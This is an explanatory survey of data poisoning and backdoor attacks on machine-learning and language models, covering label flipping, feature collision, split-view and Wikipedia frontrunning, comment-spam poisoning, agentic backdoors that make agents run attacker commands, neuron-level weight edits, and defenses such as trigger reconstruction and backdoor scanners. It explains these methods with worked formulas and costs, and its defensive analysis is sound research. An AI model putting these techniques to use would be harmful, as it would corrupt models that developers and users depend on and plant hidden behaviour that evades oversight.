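Availability poisoning makes a model so unreliable that its owner stops using it. One early attack targeted Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms. The attackers fed it suspicious-looking network traffic containing fake patterns, so that it based its signatures on the wrong features. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs. It is much harder to notice because it barely affects the results of the owner's usual accuracy tests. Some attacks target a whole subpopulation, such as all messages from one bank.

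The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. The toy spam filter described earlier gives a message containing only the word "prize" a spam probability of 0.73. If the message is correctly labeled as spam, the slope of the loss for the weight of "prize" is −0.27, so training raises the weight. Labeling it "legitimate" changes the slope to 0.73, so at the current weights, training lowers the weight almost three times as much as the correct label would raise it.

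That advantage shrinks as the false labels take effect. If nothing else distinguishes the messages, the predicted probability of spam converges during training to the share of them labeled spam, so the attacker has to mislabel more than half to get them through. Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that ruining a whole model by flipping labels may take a large percentage of poisoned examples.

### Choosing the best poison

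An attacker can do better by calculating which examples would cause the most harm. This is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization contains another:

choose P to maximize L(θ\*, V), where θ\* is the θ that minimizes L(θ, D ∪ P)

P is the poison, D is the clean training data, and V is a set of correctly labeled examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The developer solves the inner problem by training on D and P together. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P with that training in mind.

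Crafting poisoned examples is harder than evasion, where the model's parameters stay fixed and the attacker can use a gradient to decide how to change the input. Changing a poisoned example also changes the parameters that training produces, so testing each candidate exactly would require retraining the model. One shortcut, gradient alignment, is to search for examples whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would produce the attacker's chosen mistake. Ordinary training on those examples then pushes the model toward that mistake. These calculations may require full knowledge of the model and its data. Attackers without that knowledge can craft the poison on a surrogate model and rely on it also working against the target.

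Attackers often cannot choose the labels either. Anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, for example, but antivirus signatures may determine its label. A clean-label attack works even though every poisoned example has the label a person would give it. One way to do this is feature collision, which makes one example resemble another in the model's internal features:

minimize over x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

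Here t is the picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify, b is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants t assigned to, and f gives the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from a picture. The result x looks like b to a person, but the layer computes similar numbers for x and t. β sets how close x must stay to b.

Suppose a network's last layer separates cats from dogs using a single feature. Cats have values up to 4, dogs have values of 7 or more, and the boundary is at 5.5. An attacker wants the network to classify one particular dog, with a value of 7, as a cat. They alter a cat picture until its value is almost 7, and a labeler correctly marks it "cat". If the developer then fine-tunes only the last layer and fits this example, the boundary has to move to about 7. The targeted dog may then be classified as a cat, while dogs with values of 8 or more are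 unaffected.

The attack is less reliable if the developer retrains the whole network, because f changes and the two pictures may no longer match. Later methods optimize the poison against several models at once, which helps it transfer to other models. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have tested nearly all of these targeted attacks only on images.

### Moving a detector a little at a time

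Some detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something is too far from it. Suppose one places its center at the mean of 1,000 normal points, which is 0, and accepts anything within a distance of 3. The attacker wants it to accept a point at 6. They add 50 points at 3, the farthest position that raises no alarm, and the detector retrains:

new center = (1,000 × 0 + 50 × 3) / 1,050 ≈ 0.14

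The detector now accepts points up to 3.14, so the attacker puts the next 50 at that limit. The center moves to 0.28 and the limit to 3.28. Each step is slightly smaller than the last because the dataset is growing, but the limit keeps rising.

| Retrainings | Poisoned points so far | Center | Farthest accepted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
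| 10 | 500 | 1.19 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 5.04 |
| 36 | 1,800 | 3.04 | 6.04 |

Adding the same 1,800 points in one batch would move the center only to 1.93. No single batch, however large, could move it to 3, because the detector would reject any point beyond 3, but repeated retraining can move the center past 3.

The example assumes that no new normal data arrive. If each retraining discarded the old data and used 950 fresh normal points centered on 0 with 50 poisoned ones, the center would never move beyond about 0.16. An attacker therefore does best against a detector that receives little legitimate data or keeps poisoned data for a long time. Industrial plants may be at risk because their detectors often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up as equipment gradually changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker imitated faulty sensors during retraining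 so that a later attack would look normal.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get poisoned data into a large dataset.

Some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can change the pictures hosted there, but not their captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and those who download it later see different content. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during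 the year it took to compile.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages.

They then simulated an attack, without publishing any poison, by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025 percent of the dataset. They chose only images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified the target image as intended in 60 percent of attempts. In a separate test, they used poison to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as pornographic, which worked more than 90 percent of the time.

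The other method in the paper, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's schedule. Training datasets usually include Wikipedia as a snapshot, which its operators take twice a month. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The software visits articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach each one:

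expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last visit − start of the last snapshot)

An article copied seven hours into the previous snapshot will probably be copied about seven hours into the next. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues used the speed at which editors had reversed earlier changes to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2 percent in the other languages they studied. Edits are free, but the estimate ignores the rate limits and bans that would stop an attack on that scale. The researchers made no edits themselves.

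They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. They found none in LAION-400M. In another dataset, the only domain that matched had a new owner who was using it to serve advertisements.

### What has changed since 2023

After the researchers' warning, six of the datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download tool gained an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

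More recent work has moved beyond known lists and Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comment sections, where an attacker can put text on pages that belong to somebody else. They estimated the chance that poison aimed at a random page in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, would reach a training dataset. The page needs comments (3.4 percent had them), the comment has to survive the conversion from web page to plain text (71.9 percent did), and the page has to pass the quality filters (5.5 percent):

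0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

The rate improves greatly for an attacker who targets only pages with comments. Such an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to poison 250 training documents, a number that other research suggests may be enough to plant a backdoor. Automated posting could easily produce that many comments, although the estimate does not account for sites' defenses against bots. The researchers inserted comments only into stored copies of pages, not on live sites.

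Changing a model's general opinions takes far more poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the promoted company. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful answers.

| Model size | Poisoned share of training tokens | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning |
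|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

For the largest model, even 0.001 percent is roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers used. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 250,000, and most of the effect would disappear in fine-tuning. Commercial models are much larger than these and go through more training after the first stage, so the experiment gives little reason to expect comment spam to have a lasting effect on the opinions they express. It is weaker evidence about attacks with a narrower aim.

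### Was Tay poisoned?

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016. According to the Wikipedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Vassilev and colleagues treat Tay as their first real case of poisoning because it updated itself from its conversations.

Tay also had a "repeat after me" function that made it repeat whatever a user typed. This requires no learning, so an offensive tweet produced this way shows only that Tay imitated its users. Evidence of poisoning would be Tay using the offensive language again in later conversations with people who had not asked for it. According to MITRE's record of the case, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, this happened.

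Microsoft's account doesn't settle whether Tay learned the offensive phrases or only repeated them. PCWorld reported at the time that the company had not explained how the attack worked, and wrote that "many believe" Tay learned the repeated phrases. There is no public comparison of Tay's behavior with and without the hostile conversations. Some tweets were probably simple repetition and others the result of learning, but nobody outside Microsoft can say in what proportion. Tay is strong evidence that people will attack a system that learns from them, but weaker evidence of how much they changed the model.

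### Gmail and VirusTotal

At about the same time as the attack on Tay, attackers made several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which also retrained on what strangers sent it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers sent millions of emails so that later malicious messages would get through. The account gives no figures for how much the filter changed or how many more malicious messages it delivered.

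VirusTotal scans files that users submit and shares the results with security companies. Somebody submitted many slightly altered samples of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The aim was to make classifiers misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues take the case from MITRE ATLAS. They report no test of a classifier before and after the submissions, so here too the effect on any trained model remains unmeasured.

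ATLAS grades training data poisoning as "realized", according to PromptRiskDB. That grade doesn't require anyone to show that the poison changed a model.

### Artists' tools and the campaign against AI crawlers

Some people now poison data to protest against AI companies or to discourage the companies from using their work. Nightshade, which researchers released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to associate a word with the wrong thing. As with feature collision, the altered picture still looks normal to a person. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days. It also cites the developers' finding that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a chosen prompt.

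That result shows an effect on a trained model, but it comes from the developers' own experiments. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures a company has used in training, and there appears to be no public evidence that artists' uploads have damaged a commercial generator. Countermeasures have also improved. Zhang and colleagues note that tools of this kind lose strength when model developers adapt their training or enlarge the images with software before use. In 2025, researchers introduced LightShed, a program that learns to recognize and remove such alterations. An artist cannot update a picture that a company has already copied, so the company can keep it until a countermeasure is available.

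A campaign that began in early 2026 targets the crawlers that collect text and code for AI training. Website owners redirect crawlers to its best-known tool, Poison Fountain, which generates faulty text and code. Its creators regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Tarpits, a related kind of tool, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

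Zhang and colleagues traced the output of these tools from the websites toward a training dataset. They checked 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found faults, such as invented facts or code with broken logic, in 68 percent. But 93.6 percent of its code passed the filters used for a well-known code dataset, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from GitHub. Its text passed less often, at 50.8 percent for one set of filters, 13.0 percent for another and 0.1 percent for a third.

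Very little of it seems to have been collected. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of these sites, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. The version they searched was too old to contain anything from Poison Fountain. AI companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

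Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so no effect on a model has been shown. A large effect also seems unlikely at this scale. Carlini and colleagues point out that large models tolerate a lot of random error, and that tiny amounts of poison work when an attacker designs them for a particular purpose. Poison Fountain's mistakes vary between documents, which helps them escape duplicate filters but also means they don't all change a model in the same way.

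News reports can make the campaign look more successful than this. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes how Reddit users got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can draw on a new post without the model being retrained, so the episode doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model.

### Cleaning the data

The most direct defense is to find the poison and remove it before training. One early method tests each example by training with and without it, and rejects the example if it makes the model less accurate. This can catch a badly mislabeled email, but it takes a lot of computation, and it misses poisoned examples that do harm only in large numbers. In the detector example, a single point at 3 moves the center by only 0.003.

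Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest. They work best against large, crude attacks. They are less effective against clean-label poison, which has plausible content and a correct label, and against gradual attackers, who deliberately stay within the range the detector already accepts.

A more basic weakness of the filters for web datasets is that they check a document's form but not its truth. When Zhang and colleagues removed the full stops from the ends of paragraphs in tarpit text, the share that passed one set of filters fell from 91.9 to 16.4 percent, though both versions were equally meaningless. They also filtered documents from three published poisoning attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

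### Training that tolerates some poison

Robust training limits the effect of poison that gets through. A developer can ignore the training examples with the largest losses, or replace an average with a statistic that extreme values affect less. If the 1,000 normal points in the detector example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 50 points at 3 move the median to only about 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the mean. Using the median slows the attacker, who can still move it over repeated rounds of retraining.

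Some defenses come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer. For example, the developer can divide the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can affect only one vote. If an answer wins by 70 votes to 30, an attacker who adds 19 examples can at worst reduce the lead to 51 to 49.

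Because each model learns from only 1 percent of the data, it is usually less accurate. The guarantee also covers far too few poisoned examples for data from the web, where an attacker could once buy control of 41,000 images for $60. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm outputs, gives a similar kind of protection and can also lower accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that no general defense against attacks on subpopulations is possible.

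### Checking where data came from

Provenance means keeping a record of where each item came from and whether it has changed. Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely if the original image was clean and every user checks them. But websites also resize and recompress images for innocent reasons, which changes their hashes. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 62 percent. A comparison that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to pass it.

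For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to include corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90 percent of the vandalism that editors eventually reverse, while a five-minute delay would catch 50 percent. An attacker could still choose articles that few people watch, or make false edits that look reasonable.

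A record of origin also doesn't show that the source was honest. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns that standard procedures miss insiders and people who use a trusted name to alter a dataset in a public repository. Comments create a similar problem, because a reputable website may display text from anyone. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or treating pages with open comment forms as riskier. Removing all comments would also discard a lot of ordinary conversation, which developers want language models to learn from.

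## Backdoors: hidden behavior set off by a trigger

A spammer who flips labels to get the word "prize" past the toy filter has to mislabel more than half of the messages that contain it, because the correct labels on the rest offset the false ones. A backdoor attacker avoids this problem by inventing a word that no honest sender uses, such as "zqv", adding it to some spam messages, and getting those messages into the training data with the label "legitimate". No other message contains "zqv", so there are no correct labels to offset the false ones.

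Suppose training gives "zqv" a weight of −6. A spam message with a score of 2 still has a spam probability of 0.88, so the filter blocks it. Adding "zqv" lowers the score to −4 and the probability to 0.02, so the message gets through. The company's test messages don't contain the word, so the filter passes its tests.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attacker can use the trigger to cause the failure on almost any input, whereas the targeted poisoning described earlier affects only a few inputs picked in advance. But the attack works only if the trigger reaches the model while it is in use.

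*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with label flipping on simple classifiers for pictures of digits and clothes. The trigger worked at least 96.7 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought the attack to image recognition in *BadNets* (2017), which Fendley and colleagues describe as the first demonstration of poisoning in deep neural networks. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a wrong answer, such as "speed limit". They copy some of the training pictures of stop signs, paste the square onto each copy and change its label to "speed limit". They then train the network in the usual way on all the pictures together:

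minimize over θ: [sum of L(θ, x, y) over clean pictures] + [sum of L(θ, x with trigger, t) over poisoned pictures]

Here t is the wrong answer. The two sums hardly conflict, because the clean pictures don't contain the square. The network learns to recognize stop signs by their usual features, but to answer t when a picture also contains the yellow square. The attacker then delivers the model to a customer, who tests it on clean pictures and finds nothing wrong.

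The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign, and their network classified the sign as a speed limit sign. They had created the weakness that the note exploited, so they could use any pattern they liked, whereas the adversarial stickers described earlier relied on a weakness that the network already had.

### Triggers that are harder to spot

Early attacks on language models used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers, which a filter can easily detect. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how researchers then began using a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, which leaves no odd word to search for. A model might answer a plainly worded request normally but misbehave when the same request is written in the style of an old Bible translation.

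An attacker can also spread the trigger through the input. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that puts trigger words in different parts of a prompt and works only when all of them are present. Another attack spreads its triggers over several turns of a conversation. If three words each appear independently in one prompt in 1,000, all three appear together in one in a billion. Such a backdoor almost never goes off by accident, and a tester is just as unlikely to find it by chance.

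*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have also built triggers into real objects. Changes in angle and light affect these triggers as they do adversarial stickers, but the attacker can prepare for those changes by poisoning the training data with photographs of the object in many positions.

Some attackers may not need to alter the input. Fendley and colleagues include attacks triggered by something that comes up naturally, such as a political topic. The attacker then needs no access to the system in use, but has less control over when the backdoor activates.

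### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning a language model's pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

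The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

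To teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, the researchers made poisoned documents that each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so gibberish scores much higher than fluent text.

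With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the poisoned share:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
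| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 40 from the top of the table to the bottom, yet the attack works about equally well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data. The toy filter suggests another reason, which is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poison.

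The researchers tested two other behaviors. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this remained true when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

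There is little evidence on how well these backdoors survive further training. When the researchers continued training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tried only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule. They also did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

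Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described the backdoors as simple and the behaviors as low-stakes. A model can easily learn to write gibberish because any gibberish will do. The study's one seriously harmful behavior, complying with dangerous requests, required poisoned fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely access. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 poisoned web pages could make a frontier model, which is much larger and goes through far more training, do something dangerous.

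### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that types commands into a computer.

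One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. Most of the successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behavior worked far less well.

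After all the clean training, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7 percent of requests with the file path and 10.5 percent of those with the rare string. Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one. These figures count a request as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts, so an agent that produced it in only 8 percent of attempts would still score about 93 percent. This fairly measures the danger to a company whose agents meet the trigger many times a day, but it overstates the risk on any single occasion.

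The number of documents was also far larger, with a share of 0.1 percent coming to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0 to 1.4 percent. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, placing 500,000 documents would take about 12.6 million comments.

Other experiments also suggest that the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent during fine-tuning, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned an adapter, a small set of add-on weights that customizes a model.

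| Work | Behavior | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Wrong classification | 23 | Worked more than 90% of the time |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 | Never took hold |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 or more | Often took hold |
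| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, after clean training | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests, in 32 attempts each |

*SilentCall* supports the main finding of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even when 750 made up almost half of the data. The number needed is "near-constant" as the training set grows, but it can differ greatly between behaviors. Larger models are also not always easier to poison. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion.

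Researchers disagree about whether clean training removes a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent from 100 to 40 percent, and reinforcement learning left it at 44 percent. A version designed to last still worked 81 percent of the time. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on people's preferences switched off a backdoor, while the same kind of training hardly affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted.

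The difference may come from what the clean data covers. The backdoor that disappeared made models comply with harmful requests, which the clean preference data taught them to refuse. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the preference data was also about harmful requests, but the backdoor concerned computer commands. If this explanation is right, a developer can't rely on general safety training to remove a backdoor whose behavior the training doesn't cover.

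### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can change a model's parameters doesn't need to poison any data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make an agent issue a chosen command. The researchers, all at Microsoft, credit the central idea to Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which found it in February.

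They used neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer that have almost no effect on ordinary text. Each neuron reads the model's internal state h and computes an activation:

a = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds a × d to the running total from which the model chooses its next token. Its weights are the lists of numbers g, u and d. The first factor in a, silu(g · h), works as a gate. When g · h is −10, silu gives about −0.0005, so the neuron adds almost nothing, but when g · h is 5, silu gives about 4.97. The attacker sets g so the gate opens only after the trigger, and sets d to favor one particular token. A command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons, which fire one after another.

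In a model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer made the model produce the full command in at least 98.8 percent of test sessions that contained the trigger. Fitting the edits took only 23 example sessions. A model with 27 billion parameters was harder to control, producing the command in 51.0 percent of such sessions with 23 examples and 83.7 percent with 2,393. The researchers used a harmless test command and replayed recorded sessions, so these rates do not measure how often live agents would cause damage. The edited versions of the larger model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and few customers would find that difference suspicious.

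The attacker needs access to alter the stored model and could get it through a stolen account, a compromised storage system or a job at the developer. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Malicious clients in federated learning

Federated learning gives outsiders a legitimate way to change a model's parameters. It lets many phones, hospitals or other clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model. Every client trains it on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters, Δ. The server then averages the changes from all n clients:

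new θ = old θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

A malicious client can return any numbers, which makes a form of model poisoning possible. Suppose 100 clients train the toy spam filter, and an attacker who controls one of them wants to give "zqv" a weight of −6. If that client returns a change of −6 for the weight, averaging shrinks the effect to −0.06. If it returns −600, the weight moves by −6 in a single round.

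The server can limit how much any client may change a weight. With a limit of 10, the attacker can move the weight by only 0.1 per round, but will still reach −6 after 60 rounds. Honest clients won't undo the change, because their messages don't contain "zqv" and so their training doesn't affect its weight. Using the median would stop this attacker, since 99 of the 100 clients return zero for that weight. But it would also discard anything that only a minority of honest clients have learned, such as words from a less common language.

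Honest clients can also introduce a backdoor if their data is poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) spread poisoned examples across honest clients' data. With less than 10 percent of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 85 percent of the time. Defenses designed to detect malicious clients missed the attack because all the clients were honest.

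### Backdoored models and malicious model files

People also use "backdoor" for a different threat, in which a downloaded model file contains ordinary malware. Microsoft explains the distinction in a February 2026 post. A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some file formats let a model file include code that runs when someone loads it, so the malware can run before anyone uses the model.

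Malware scanners can look for such instructions, and a format that stores only numbers keeps them out. Neither measure helps against a backdoored model, because its weights are ordinary numbers. The harm comes later, when the model produces a bad answer or an agent carries out a command the model wrote.

Security companies have found malicious files in circulation. JFrog in 2024 and ReversingLabs in 2025 reported models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, whose files gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. Some of these uploads may have been tests, and the companies did not identify any victims. There appears to be no public case, however, of a criminal using backdoored weights against a victim. Zeng and colleagues describe the nearest example, a proof of concept. In 2023, Mithril Security edited a language model to state one particular falsehood and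 uploaded it to Hugging Face, and the model still performed normally on standard tests.

In a coding agent, a backdoored model can now lead to the same result as a malicious file. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause attackers' code to run on a user's machine. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on somebody else's dataset, or starts from somebody else's checkpoint, could therefore install a backdoor without opening a suspicious file.

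### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to work backward to the trigger. For an image classifier, the defender takes each class t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to it:

minimize over m and q: [average of L(θ, (1 − m) × x + m × q, t)] + λ × (size of m)

The mask m marks the pixels the patch covers, q gives their colors, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. If the search finds patches of about 200 pixels for most classes but one of only nine pixels for "speed limit", the small patch is probably a trigger.

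Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models than in image models. The defender doesn't know which output to look for, and can't adjust text in tiny steps as they can a pixel's value. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers.

The scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026 uses three signs of a backdoor to narrow the search. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on, so prompting them with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat can make them repeat pieces of those examples, including the trigger. A trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the defender doesn't have to find the exact string. The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments,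 scores them against these signs and returns them as a ranked list.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 10 percent false alarm rate would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers can only reach over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

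*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will leak its trigger. The researchers used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter and had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the hidden behavior. The result suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone is much harder to recover than a fixed phrase, though the researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner.

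### Inspecting the model

A defender can also search the weights for signs of tampering. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited models but reached no verdict on 99 percent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93 percent of the clean models, but also 41 percent of the edited ones.

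A detector that an AI agent built for this attack did better. In a test, it caught 91.4 percent of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. It would still be difficult to use on a public model library, because if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would raise about 106 false alarms for every backdoored model it caught.

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger, breaking their internal activity into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

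The most reliable way to check a model for a backdoor is to compare its weights with those of a trusted original. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while the attack by Zeng and colleagues changes a few by a lot. But if the poisoning happened during pretraining, the comparison won't reveal the backdoor, because the original contains it too.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. Suppose a set of animal photographs contains 200 pictures with a red ball in the corner, all labeled "dog". An attacker may have added the balls, or dogs may like playing with red balls. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases. Any detector given only this dataset or a model trained on it must then give the same answer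 in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

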